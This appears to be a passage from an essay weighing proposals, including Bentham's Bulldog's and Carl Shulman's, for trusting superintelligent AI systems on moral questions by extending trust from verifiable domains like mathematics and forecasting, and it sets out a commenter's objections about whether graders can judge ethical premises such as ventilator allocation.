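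A commenter on Forethought's website, where the proposal appeared, replied that this assumption is not at all obvious. It seems true of some parts of philosophy. Most philosophers can recognise a contradiction or a counterexample once someone has pointed it out, even if they would never have found it themselves. But suppose an AI system offers a valid argument from the premise that years of life are all that matters in allocating ventilators. A grader can check that the conclusion follows, but to judge whether the premise is true, the grader has to answer the question the two doctors disagreed on.

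Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ladder could fail in a similar way. The ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, in which case greater competence could lead in several directions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already know many things nobody can verify, such as that stars still exist after moving beyond the visible universe. Whatever lets people know such things could perhaps let AI systems know them too. The reader who questioned the ladder's assumption also objected that people know this about stars because observation strongly supports the physics that implies it. The example therefore gives little reason to think reflection alone can settle ethics.

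Bentham's Bulldog prefers a plan by Carl Shulman that takes more account of this point. Developers would build several superintelligent systems with different rules for forming beliefs, such as how much weight to give to intuition or simplicity. They would see which rules did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, where people can check the results, and then ask those systems about philosophy. This again extends trust from questions people can check to questions they can't. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the rules that work best in physics may be the wrong ones for ethics. Developers could also test the systems on philosophical questions whose answers seem clear, but they would have to decide which answers count as clear. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60 per cent chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral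 questions.

Both plans could also check whether separately developed systems agree, though such systems may share mistakes, as AI judges do. If two systems that graders considered equally competent gave opposite answers about the ventilator, at least one would be wrong despite satisfying its graders, provided the question has a correct answer.
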